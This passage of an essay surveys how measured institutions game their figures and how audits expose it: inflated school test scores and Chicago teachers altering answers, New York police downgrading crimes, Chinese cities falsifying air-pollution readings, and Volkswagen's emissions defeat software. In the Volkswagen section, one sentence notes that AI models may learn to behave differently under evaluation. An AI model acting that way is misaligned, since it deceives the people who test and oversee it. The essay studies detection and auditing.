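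Lack of effort does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers gave other pupils a parallel version of the current official test, again with nothing at stake, and their scores came within a month of the official ones. The evidence for reading was less consistent. Reading scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months, but in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests.

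Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, accepts that a gap between results on tests with different content never definitively proves score inflation. But he notes that many studies have found scores rising quickly on the test that carries consequences and slowly or not at all on the one that does not. He finds many of these results hard to explain credibly without some inflation.

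### Detecting teachers who changed answers

Coaching pupils for a test need not be dishonest, but some teachers also cheated. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by Chicago teachers, using every answer that pupils in grades three to eight gave on the city's multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

Their first indicator was an implausible swing in scores. If a teacher alters answers, the class makes a large gain that year and a small gain or a loss the next, because the pupils did not learn anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 against all other classes, ranked the same pupils' gain in the following year, and combined the two:

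swing = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks in the middle both times scores 0.5. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 and then return to 0.5, for a score of 1.15. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then drops to 0.10 scores 1.71.

The second indicator was suspicious answer patterns. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked whether answers across a class were unusually similar, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

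Neither indicator is proof of cheating on its own. The two were only weakly related in most classes, but the share of classes with extreme score swings rose steeply among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship from the middle of the range into this tail and counted the extreme swings above that line as cheating, much as the English inspectors had extended a line past the eight-minute ambulance limit. They estimated that serious cheating took place in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year.

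The true rate of cheating was probably higher. When the researchers altered real answer sheets, changing six answers for half the students in a class, their method caught fewer than 60 per cent of cases. It wrongly flagged good teachers whose classes made similar gains only 2 per cent of the time.

In spring 2002 the city let them test their predictions by retesting more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. The reading results, as gains since the previous spring in the test's own points, were:

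| Type of class | Classes | Gain on official test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 39 | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Ordinary gain, suspicious answers | 20 | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 24 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The average gain across the city was 14.3. The suspected classes lost more than half of their gains, while the classes of apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. Chicago used the results to start disciplinary action against some staff.

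Teachers also cheated more under pressure. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began to hold back pupils with low scores. Cheating then rose in low-achieving classes but not in the others, although the city did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the study. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat.

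Even so, cheating this blatant was too rare to raise the city's average much. At most about 2 per cent of classes cheated on any one test. If each added 16 points, as the worst offenders in the reading retest did, the average would have risen by only a third of a point. Subtler cheating may have raised it further, but gaps as large as those in Texas and Kentucky probably came mostly from coaching and narrower teaching.

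### Attention to pupils near the pass mark

The Chicago policy and the federal law both counted how many pupils reached a set level. If the pass mark is 60, raising one pupil's score from 58 to 61 improves the school's result, but raising another's from 20 to 40 does not. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) studied the scores of Chicago fifth graders after the 1996 reform and again after the federal law. Both times, pupils in the middle of the range improved noticeably in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did not improve, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

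This is displacement between pupils rather than between subjects, and the pass rate does not show it. Whoever sets the pass mark in effect decides which pupils get extra help. Teachers who cheated were similarly selective. Jacob and Levitt found that they were most likely to alter the answers of pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally.

### Real learning under accountability

The second test, NAEP, also provides the best evidence that accountability did some good. Texas fourth graders gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on it in mathematics from 1992 to 1996, substantially more than pupils nationwide, though their gains on TAAS were larger.

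*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) compared states that already held schools accountable before the federal law with states that did not. The law brought a bigger change to the second group, so if NAEP scores there departed further from their earlier trend, the law is the likely cause. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, close to the effect of small classes in Tennessee. Eighth graders also gained in mathematics, especially those from low-achieving groups. Reading did not improve in either grade. If the law also raised scores in states with earlier policies, the comparison understates its effect.

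Dee and Jacob found gains among low scorers too, but Neal and Schanzenbach did not find them in Chicago. This may be because a pupil who is weak by national standards can be near the middle in a poor city, and so close enough to the pass mark to receive help. Neither study tests that explanation.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011), a broader review of incentives, concludes that distortion alone is not a reason to reject them, because real gains can outweigh it. But anyone who takes test scores at face value is likely to grossly exaggerate the benefits, and if real learning gains are small, the drawbacks may outweigh them even when scores have soared. Phys.org's summary of the report (2011) adds that incentive programmes had not consistently raised achievement, though school penalties like those in the federal law had some of the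 larger effects.

### Conditions for a useful audit

An audit measure has to stay out of the reward system. *Educational Measurement* (2026) warns that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes use is not enough to justify using it for accountability. NAEP's good record therefore wouldn't guarantee that its scores would remain valid if schools' budgets came to depend on them. States already care about their NAEP results. For example, the Kentucky Department of Education celebrated one in a 2025 press release, *Kentucky sees gain in 4th-grade math scores*.

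An audit test can mislead if it excludes more pupils than before, a risk that had arisen earlier in Kentucky. The state's fourth-grade reading score on NAEP rose by 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998, but the share of pupils excluded from the calculation, mostly because of disabilities, rose from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. Lauress Wise, commissioned by the federal statistics agency to investigate, used the state's own test to estimate how the excluded pupils would have scored. Education Week (1999) reported that the exclusions had a modest effect and that the gain was still "clearly significant" in the worst case.

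Using new questions stops people from preparing for particular items, which is also a problem for AI benchmarks when their questions get into training data. But it makes progress difficult to measure. Neal explains that if this year's questions are all new and untested, a rise in scores could mean either better pupils or easier questions. Test makers solve this by trying questions out in advance or by repeating some, often a fifth or more of the previous year's test. Repeating questions gives teachers a reason to drill pupils on old papers. Neal therefore proposes two tests. One, with no consequences for teachers, would repeat questions and track achievement over time. The other would avoid repetition and predictable formats and would only rank the pupils taking it, which is enough for judging teachers.

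Sampling lets the audit cover more material at lower cost, and surveys of crime victims also use it to check police figures. However, because NAEP tests only a sample of students, it can show that scores are inflated across a state but not which schools are responsible. Identifying those schools requires retesting particular classes, as Chicago did.

Who controls the sample also matters. In 1999 the Texas education agency gave a national test to some pupils, who scored slightly above the national norm in most subjects. But each school had chosen which classes took part, so Klein and colleagues could conclude little from the result. The 1991 study needed consent from the districts it was checking. Many refused because of the political risk, and one withdrew weeks before the tests were due.

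## Police crime dashboards and victim surveys

Police forces write the crime reports from which their own results are calculated, whereas American schools took state tests written by others. Officers decide whether to take a report and which offence to record. Some governments also fund victim surveys, in which interviewers ask members of the public about crimes they have suffered. These surveys can provide a check on police figures, much as NAEP did for state test scores.

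### CompStat and its copies

In 1994 New York's police commissioner, William Bratton, introduced a management system called CompStat, short for "compare statistics". Precincts sent in crime figures every week, and computers plotted the incidents on maps. At regular meetings, top officials questioned precinct commanders about their local figures and what they were doing to reduce them. The most important figures were for index crime, a group of serious offences that includes murder, rape, robbery and burglary.

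The maps were meant to help police find patterns and send officers where they were needed, and the meetings to keep commanders and patrol officers working hard. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) reports that the department repeatedly publicised a fall of almost 80 per cent in index crime since 1990. Criminologists still disagree about how much of that fall the police caused.

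Serious crime figures tend to dominate police dashboards because the other measures are weak. Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, notes that few departments regularly survey citizens and that clearance rates are hard to measure consistently. Response times and arrest counts measure how active officers are rather than whether their work is effective.

Of 166 American police agencies that answered a survey in 2011, 79 per cent used CompStat. Baltimore extended the idea to the rest of city government in 2000 with CitiStat, which made department heads answer to the mayor's office for figures on their services. The federal government adopted a milder version. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2013) describes a 2010 law that requires the leaders of federal agencies to hold data-driven performance reviews every quarter. *Delivering Better Results Using Frequent,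 Data-Driven Reviews* reports that the Treasury's deputy secretary met each bureau in turn with a carefully vetted agenda.

### Downgrading offences

Commanders have much more control over how their officers record crime than over how much of it happens. Retired New York officers told Eterno and colleagues about several ways of downgrading crimes. Officers could record a burglary as criminal trespass. One retired officer saw a robbery split into two misdemeanours, a larceny and an assault. Officers also recorded thefts as "lost property", or lowered the value of the stolen goods to keep the offence below grand larceny. The Society Pages describes an earlier survey in which some senior officers said that commanders or their aides went to crime scenes to persuade victims to change their accounts or not to file complaints.

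Downgrading crimes also makes the maps less reliable. Eckhouse (2020), in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability*, describes a string of related sexual assaults in one New York neighbourhood in 2002. Police under pressure to show weekly reductions had recorded them as trespassing or other misdemeanours. Nobody saw the pattern until officers caught the attacker two months later and he confessed.

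To find out how common manipulation was, Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retired New York officers in 2012. Nearly half replied, and 1,770 of the replies were usable. The officers said whether they personally knew of any crime report that someone had changed to make the figures look better. They also rated the pressure from management on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Retired 1981–93 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–12 |
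|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of altered reports | 30% | 35% | 56% |
| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Part of the jump to 56 per cent may come from the survey's design. The researchers told everyone who retired in 1994 or later to describe only what had happened since 1994, so an officer who retired in 1996 had two or three years to come across an altered report, while one who retired in 2010 had about 16. The same instruction probably makes the early CompStat years look better than they were compared with the years before, because officers who retired before 1994 could draw on their whole careers.

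The pressure ratings don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion. Officers who reported more pressure to downgrade were more likely to know of altered reports, regardless of when they retired. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 36 per cent higher odds, while each extra point of pressure to report accurately was associated with 12 per cent lower odds. Eterno and colleagues suggest that manipulation grew because crime had already fallen so far that further reductions were hard to achieve. That would be a form of the ratchet effect, in which each year's success makes the next year's target harder to meet.

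The survey cannot show how many reports officers altered or how much of the fall in crime was false. Many officers may know of manipulation even if it affects a small share of offences. The sample came from a register of retirees who had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, and Eterno and colleagues think this made the sample friendlier to the police than average.

### Audits by insiders and outsiders

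CompStat's defenders point out that New York audited its own crime reports. City Journal's *Compstat and its enemies* counts 11 confirmed cases of intentional misreporting since 2002, after which four commanding officers lost their commands. But 11 is small compared with the 245 officers in the survey's last group who said they knew of five or more altered reports. Outsiders also had trouble checking the reports. In 2005 the department refused to show them to the head of the city's commission on police corruption, who resigned after the mayor declined to overrule the department.

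Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors in 2011 to review the audits. According to DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013), they called the audit programme "robust" and "professional". They also found that egregious errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors had reviewed the reports, which "in the worst light" meant that the supervisors were complicit. Morganteen (2013) reports that correcting the errors could add more than 2,000 grand larcenies to the 2009 total, and that the department did not track how it disciplined those responsible. The prosecutors could not subpoena evidence. They also reviewed the audit system rather than the original complaints, so their findings do not estimate how much crime New York had downgraded in total.

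The errors an audit can find depend on which records the auditor compares. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2023) compared officers' written accounts of assaults with the offence codes they had chosen, and found that 3.1 per cent of the codes were wrong. It also reviewed the rules for CompStat figures and found that they undercounted offences against victims in its sample by 24 per cent. But the auditors took the written accounts as given, so they would have missed an account that an officer had rewritten to fit a lesser offence, or a crime that nobody wrote down.

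In 2013, Washington's police closed an independent unit that checked crime reports, and they never replaced it, The Washington Informer reports. In July 2026, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* made five recommendations, including a new office for data integrity. The police agreed to all five, but would not let their new reviewers check emergency call records, which a different agency holds and which could reveal calls that never led to a crime report. The inspector general had not tested whether the crime figures were accurate, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*.

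Recording errors can distort the trend in police crime figures as well as the total, because the error rate is unlikely to stay constant when the pressure to show a fall is increasing. Police sometimes reply that constant errors do not matter. When journalists found that Los Angeles had misclassified violent crimes, the department argued that a steady error rate would affect the total but not the trend, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission. That is true if the rate is steady. If police always miss a fifth of crimes, a 10 per cent fall in crime still appears as a 10 per cent fall.

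### Minor arrests and "unfounded" rapes

Most of the New York evidence concerns one department, whereas Eckhouse compared 47 large American cities before and after they adopted CompStat. The study used data from 1990 to 2013 and controlled for nationwide year-to-year changes.

Manipulation is usually invisible in national data, which contain only the altered figures, but rape is an exception. American police can declare a reported crime "unfounded" if they conclude it did not happen, and the FBI counts these decisions. Eckhouse reasoned that officers could use the common but mistaken belief that false rape reports are frequent as cover for removing cases. After cities adopted CompStat, the share of rapes declared unfounded rose by about 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 6.8 per cent. The share of murders and car thefts declared unfounded did not change, as it should have if better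 record-keeping were the cause.

Arrests for minor offences, such as drug possession and disorderly conduct, rose by about 3,500 a year in a typical city outside New York, or 12 per cent of the median. Recorded serious crime did not fall, even though any downgrading of offences would have made it appear to, so the figures offer little support for CompStat's main promise. Pasha, Kroll and Ash did find some reduction in crime in small and medium-sized cities, but the cities that adopted CompStat were already on different trends from the others. They also found that CompStat increased the risk of arrest for black people, especially juveniles.

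Eckhouse explains the minor arrests with a model in which a supervisor cannot distinguish an idle officer from one whose long investigation has not yet produced anything. Suppose an officer values a quiet shift at 7, a long investigation at 6 and a round of minor arrests at 4. The arrests always give the officer something to show, but the investigation does so only one time in four. An officer who has nothing to show when the supervisor checks loses 8. The average value of each choice is then:

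| Chance of a check | Quiet shift | Investigation | Minor arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 25% | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | 4 |

The officer idles when checks are rare and makes minor arrests when they are frequent. No level of checking leads the officer to choose the investigation, even though, when nobody is checking, the officer prefers it to minor arrests. Under constant checks, the officer would choose the investigation only if its value to them were more than 10. Closer monitoring can therefore reduce idleness and still drive out slow, uncertain work, such as cultivating informants or building trust in a neighbourhood.

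Eckhouse cannot rule out that cities adopted CompStat when they were turning to tougher policing anyway. But the typical city in the sample adopted it in 2003, about two decades after the idea of cracking down on minor disorder became well known, and local newspapers mostly treated CompStat as a routine change in technology.

### Crimes missing from English and Welsh records

In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales (HMIC) checked whether officers had properly recorded more than 8,000 reports of crime from the public. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* reports that police had failed to record 19 per cent of the crimes, which amounts to more than 800,000 a year. The failure was worst for some of the most serious offences. A third of violent crimes and 26 per cent of sexual offences went unrecorded, according to BBC News' *Police fail to record one in five of all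 crimes*. HMIC had already identified 14 unrecorded rapes in its interim findings.

The inspectors found weak or absent supervision of crime recording, and they did not treat every missing crime as a deliberate omission. In NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), the chief constable responsible for crime recording nationally listed workload and misunderstood rules as factors alongside "target culture". The estimate also excludes crimes that victims never reported to the police.

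The Crime Survey for England and Wales covers many of those. Interviewers ask a large random sample of people living in private households which crimes they have suffered in the past 12 months, whether or not they told the police. The police play no part in collecting the answers, and no officer's career depends on what one household says. Because interviewers also ask whether the police came to know of each crime, statisticians can estimate how many reported crimes the police left out. Suppose that burglary stays the same for two years but the police become less careful about recording it:

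| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries, estimated from the survey | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Burglaries that victims say they reported | 500 | 500 |
| Burglaries in police records | 450 | 350 |

Police figures show burglary falling by 22 per cent, while the survey shows no change. The share of reported burglaries that the police record has dropped from 90 to 70 per cent. In the years before 2014, recorded crime in England and Wales did fall faster than the survey's estimates for comparable offences, which was one reason to suspect the police figures.

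The survey has large gaps. It cannot count murders because it relies on interviewing victims, and it leaves out crimes against businesses and offences such as drug possession that have no direct victim. The sample excludes homeless people and those in prisons and care homes. Some victims forget a crime or do not want to tell an interviewer, and rare offences produce too few cases for a reliable trend. Like NAEP, the survey can reveal a national problem but cannot identify the police station responsible. To do that, inspectors have to compare individual crime reports with police records.

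Victim surveys also need enough money and enough respondents. Eterno and colleagues report that the American equivalent has had funding problems, and that researchers who used it to check New York's police figures could not comment on manipulation. They add that victims rarely know how the police classified their report.

In January 2014, before the inspectorate published its findings, the statistics regulator withdrew the official quality mark from police-recorded crime figures because of mounting evidence that the underlying records were unreliable. The mark was then called "National Statistics" and is now called "accredited official statistics". The government kept publishing the figures every quarter, and they still lacked the mark a decade later, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). The Office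 attributed the remaining difficulties partly to differences in the computer systems that the 44 forces use to record crime and in how much checking they do.

If police go from recording 67 per cent of violent crimes to recording 90 per cent, recorded violence will rise by 34 per cent even if the number of violent crimes stays the same. A minister who punishes forces for that rise will teach them to stop improving their recording. Counts of AI incidents are ambiguous in the same way. Many incidents go unreported, so a higher count may reflect better reporting rather than more incidents.

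### Whether managers learn from the figures

Accurate figures are of little use if managers only collect them. The US federal government required agencies to measure their performance from 1993, and the Bush administration added a scorecard for individual programmes. Brookings' *Do performance reforms change how federal managers manage* found that managers' involvement in either reform generally had little direct effect on whether they used the data to improve their programmes.

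Public management scholars Donald Moynihan and Alexander Kroll examined whether the quarterly reviews introduced by the 2010 law worked better. Their study, described by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016), used official surveys of federal managers from before and after the law and looked separately at four uses of data, including solving problems. Managers who experienced the new routines, which included goals shared between agencies, a short list of priorities and the quarterly reviews, reported using data more. Well-run reviews were associated with more use of data than poorly run ones.

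However, these are managers' own accounts. A manager who likes data may rate the reviews highly and claim to use their results, in which case the reviews would not be the cause of the reported use. Managers may also use data to work on a problem without solving it.

Ed Gerrish analysed 2,188 estimates, from 49 studies, of how performance management affects the performance of public organisations. Another article by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) summarises his results. The average effect was positive but small, and merely measuring performance typically had a negligible effect. Systems that followed good practice had effects two to three times as large as the average. Good practice included training, support from leaders, voluntary participation and a focus on the organisation's mission. How an organisation ran the system seemed to matter more than whether it was a police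 force or a hospital.

Some of this advantage may reflect self-selection, since organisations that volunteer for a system are probably keener to improve. Each study also contributed about 45 estimates on average, so the estimates are not all independent. Where researchers judged a police system by recorded crime, any downgrading of offences would have counted as better performance.

Benchmarking, or comparing similar organisations, may help managers learn as well as putting pressure on them. The Public Policy Institute for Wales' *Performance management and Public Service Improvement* concludes that measures imposed on a whole field of organisations seem the most effective, provided there are enough organisations to compete with and learn from one another. A police chief who sees that burglary has fallen in a similar town can ask what that town did, which a comparison with the chief's own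 figures from last year doesn't allow. But the chief can only learn from the comparison if both towns record burglary in the same way.

People can also misread accurate figures. Martin Baekgaard and Søren Serritzlew showed a representative sample of Danes how many operations had gone well or badly at two hospitals. When the hospitals were labelled "public" and "private", respondents tended to think complications were more likely at the public one, although the data showed the opposite. They picked the better hospital when the labels were "A" and "B". An official who already believes a precinct is badly run could make the same mistake with its crime figures.

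### Meetings that diagnose and meetings that humiliate

Retired officers remembered New York's CompStat meetings mainly for the fear they caused. One told Eterno and colleagues that most commanders "played the numbers game to some degree" to avoid being degraded in front of their peers. Another said commanders "lived in mortal fear" of embarrassment or removal. Several thought CompStat had begun well and gone wrong later.

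When the figures are used in a meeting to diagnose problems instead of to punish, commanders have little reason to falsify them, and may even report bad news early in the hope of getting extra patrols or advice. The IBM Center for The Business of Government similarly distinguishes reviews focused on accountability from those focused on learning, though it considers both useful in the right setting.

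Gentler meetings alone would not be enough. England's hospital targets relied on public shame and still shortened waits, and an easygoing meeting can let a poor commander carry on. The New York survey suggests that senior officers should also press for accuracy. In CompStat's first years, officers felt more pressure both to cut crime and to record it honestly. Later, the pressure to cut crime kept growing while the pressure for honesty fell, and reports of manipulation were most common in that period. Officials could question a sudden fall in crime as closely as a sudden rise, and have reports checked by someone who does not answer to the precinct.

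The evidence suggests that harsh meetings cause manipulation, but it is not strong. Officers, relying on memory, linked manipulation to management pressure in general, and the meetings were only one source of that pressure. The federal surveys found that well-run reviews were associated with greater use of data, but they did not measure humiliation or gaming. A convincing test would have similar police departments use the same figures in different kinds of meeting and judge the results by victim surveys instead of police records.

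## Air-quality monitors in China and car emissions tests in Europe

People can influence an instrument's reading even though the reading, unlike a police crime report, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment about what to write. Someone has to decide where the instrument stands, keep it working and set the conditions for the reading. In Chinese cities, local governments did this, and their officials needed good air-quality readings to win promotion. In Europe, carmakers tested their own cars in laboratories, under conditions they knew in advance.

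### How blue-sky days affected careers

From 2000, China required 113 major cities to publish a daily air pollution index. Cities scored three pollutants on a common scale, and the index was the highest of the three scores, usually the one for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across). A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day".

The central government graded each city's environmental record every year. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for air quality between 2006 and 2010, where *p* is the share of blue-sky days in the year:

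points = 20 × (*p* − 30%) / 55%

A city got no points if its share of blue-sky days was below 30 per cent and the full 20 points if it was above 85 per cent. Between those limits, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, and cleaner air earned nothing on a day when the pollution index stayed above 100. A city also needed 80 per cent blue-sky days, and from 2007 85 per cent, to qualify for a national "model city" award, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2012) explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*. Mayors' chances of promotion depended partly on their environmental results, though economic growth still mattered more.

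The cities reported their own readings, and nobody validated them. Officials could report a lower number. They could also discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment, because a daily PM10 average needed only 12 hours of data. In Chengdu in 2007, 52 days fell just under the cut-off and none just over it, according to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*.

As in English emergency departments, bunching of this kind does not prove that the data are false. A city close to its target might shut factories for a few days, which really does clean the air. But Ghanem and Zhang argue that no city can control its pollution precisely enough to stop just below the cut-off, so they treated a sudden drop in the number of days at that point as suspicious.

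The test used confidential pollutant concentrations because the published index can show a false gap. For sulphur dioxide, an index point just above 100 covers a range of concentrations about three times as wide as a point just below, so about three times as many days would fall on the higher point even if every city reported honestly.

In 61 of the 111 cities with results, the PM10 readings for 2001–2010 had a suspicious gap at the cut-off. Chance alone would have produced gaps in five or six cities. Ghanem and Zhang found no such pattern for the other two pollutants, which seldom decided whether a day counted as blue-sky. The suspicious readings tended to come on days when there was little wind to disperse the pollution but the air was clear enough that residents could not easily see it.

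A later study, *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of the blue-sky days it reported each year. Neither study's method would detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading.

### The switch to automatic monitors

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly pollution readings, which were typically higher than the official ones. Public distrust grew, and in 2012 the government revised its standards and started to automate its monitoring network. Automated stations sent readings to the central government and the public in real time, and the system raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations differed too much.

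Cities switched in waves, with the first 74 required to finish by 1 January 2013 and another 116 by 1 January 2014. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) studied 654 stations in 123 of these cities, comparing readings from just before and just after each city's switch. Changing how a station transmits data doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings would measure how much pollution the city had been hiding. Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, equal to 35 per cent of the average reading after the switch.

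The researchers then considered other explanations for the jump. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings taken by American consulates in five cities changed at the switch. The weather did not change abruptly either. New equipment could not explain the jump, because the stations kept their old PM10 instruments and bought new ones only for pollutants they had not measured before. The new system did require more hours of data per day, but Greenstone and colleagues calculated that this could not have produced the jump by itself.

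Cities could also switch before their deadline, and some might have picked a clean season to disguise the change. Among the 84 cities that switched on the deadline itself, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. Over the following year, reported PM10 in the first wave stayed roughly 24 to 32 per cent above the level implied by the trend in cities that had not yet switched.

Sulphur dioxide readings showed no significant jump and nitrogen dioxide only a small one, so cities seem to have falsified mainly the number they were judged on. A jump of 35 micrograms is also too large to come only from lowering borderline readings to just under the cut-off, so many cities must have been lowering readings that were well away from it.

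The amount of cheating varied by city. Of the 74 cities with data complete enough to study separately, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air hid more pollution. Ghanem and Zhang had found the clearest gaps in richer cities, but their statistic measures how confident one can be that a gap exists, and a city can hide a lot of pollution without leaving a gap.

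Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the cut-offs after the switch. Online searches for face masks tripled. Some of the increase probably came from the publicity around the new network, but before the switch people had been using false figures to decide whether to protect themselves.

### Cotton yarn, contracts and clean air near the station

Automation protected readings on their way from the station to Beijing, but people could still tamper with the air that reached the sensor. In early 2016 a man in Xi'an used a station's move to a new site to get its key and memorise its password. He and others then stuffed the samplers with cotton yarn. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104* records that between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March the station's PM10 reading fell from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures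 in an audit, but the environment ministry had already used false data in its ranking of 74 cities. A court jailed five people for between 15 and 22 months.

In Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi province, the head of the environmental bureau told an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. People tampered with six air-quality stations more than 100 times in a year before the national centre reported abnormal readings, according to China Daily's *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018). Courts sentenced 16 people.

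By then the central government had taken the upkeep of the stations away from the cities. In 2016 it gave the work to six outside firms, which it chose by tender and paid itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving the firms other business. The chance that a city awarded a contract to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not, and officials took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. They estimate that collusion in these cities undid between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement from the reform.

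That estimate is shakier than the one for automation. Yang (2026), in a discussion of *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, notes that the satellite data have a resolution of 10 kilometres. If a city moves dirty factories from 2 to 8 kilometres away from a station, pollution at the station really falls but the satellite average stays the same, which looks just like tampering. Cities also run their own monitors and may hire the firm that is already there for convenience. Even if the contracts were bribes, Yang adds, cheating had become more expensive than when the city's own bureau could do it for nothing.

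There is good evidence that cities cleaned up selectively. *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses satellite data to compare areas within 3 kilometres of a monitor with areas farther away. After automation, pollution near the monitors was 3.2 per cent lower by comparison, while the effect on cities as a whole was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper also identifies 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly described special measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions and dust suppression. The contrast was sharpest in cities that had previously falsified their data and, once automation prevented this, cleaned the air around the monitors instead.

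The same displacement happened on China's rivers, where a monitoring station can detect only pollution released upstream. He, Wang and Zhang found that local officials regulated polluters just upstream of a station more tightly and neglected those downstream.

Chinese law now covers more of these methods. A national environmental code that took effect in August 2026 bans substituting samples and altering monitoring conditions, as well as forging records. A month later, the environment minister still called fraud by monitoring agencies a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

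### The laboratory driving cycle

Since 2009 the European Union has limited the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The official figure comes from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of accelerating, cruising and stopping, called a driving cycle. The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars, but engineers also know in advance which driving will be measured. A manufacturer can therefore meet its limit by reducing emissions in the test but hardly at all on the road.

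The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has tracked the difference between cars' official and on-road CO2 emissions for years, mostly using fuel logs that drivers post on a German website. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) compares new combustion and hybrid cars from 2009 and 2022, with both official figures on the scale of the old test. Official emissions fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, but on-road emissions fell only from 172 to 162, so nearly two-thirds of the reported improvement did not occur in actual driving.

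From 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory test meant to resemble real driving more closely. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in their update of *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, bring together the estimates of how far road emissions exceed official ones, leaving out plug-in hybrids:

| Year of registration | Laboratory test | Source of road figure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' logs | 4% |
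| 2016 | Old | Drivers' logs | 37% |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' logs | 8% |
| 2022 | New | Drivers' logs | 14% |
| 2021 | New | Meters in cars | 18% |
| 2023 | New | Meters in cars | 19% |

The logs and the meters cover different groups of drivers, so the fairest estimate of the new test's effect is the fall in the gap from 37 to 8 per cent in the logs. The gap then began to widen again. A newer analysis of the logs puts it at 11 to 12 per cent for 2021–2023 and also shows it rising. ICCT had expected this. When the new test arrived, CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) quoted ICCT's European director, Peter Mock, warning that the procedure contained new loopholes.

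### Volkswagen and tests on the road

Designing a car around a known test is a grey area, but Volkswagen went much further. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. A laboratory test is easy to detect because the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published schedule. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* draws a parallel with AI models, which may learn to behave differently under evaluation without anyone instructing them to.

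A more realistic driving cycle would not have stopped Volkswagen, because engineers can program software to recognise a new cycle as easily as an old one. On-road testing makes that much harder, because a tester attaches portable equipment to the exhaust and drives in ordinary traffic, where the route, weather and speed vary. The surest way for a manufacturer to pass is to keep the emission controls working whenever the car is moving. By 2017 the EU limited how far road emissions of air pollutants could exceed the laboratory standard, but it had no such limit for CO2, so manufacturers could still benefit from a gap between laboratory and road CO2 emissions.

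### Fuel meters in ordinary use

For CO2, the EU chose to monitor cars in everyday use. Since 2021 new cars have had to carry a meter that records all the fuel they use and the distance they travel, so there is no test for software to recognise. Garages read the meter during repairs, and since 2023 inspectors have also read it at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. The European Environment Agency (2026) publishes the results, most recently for 2024.

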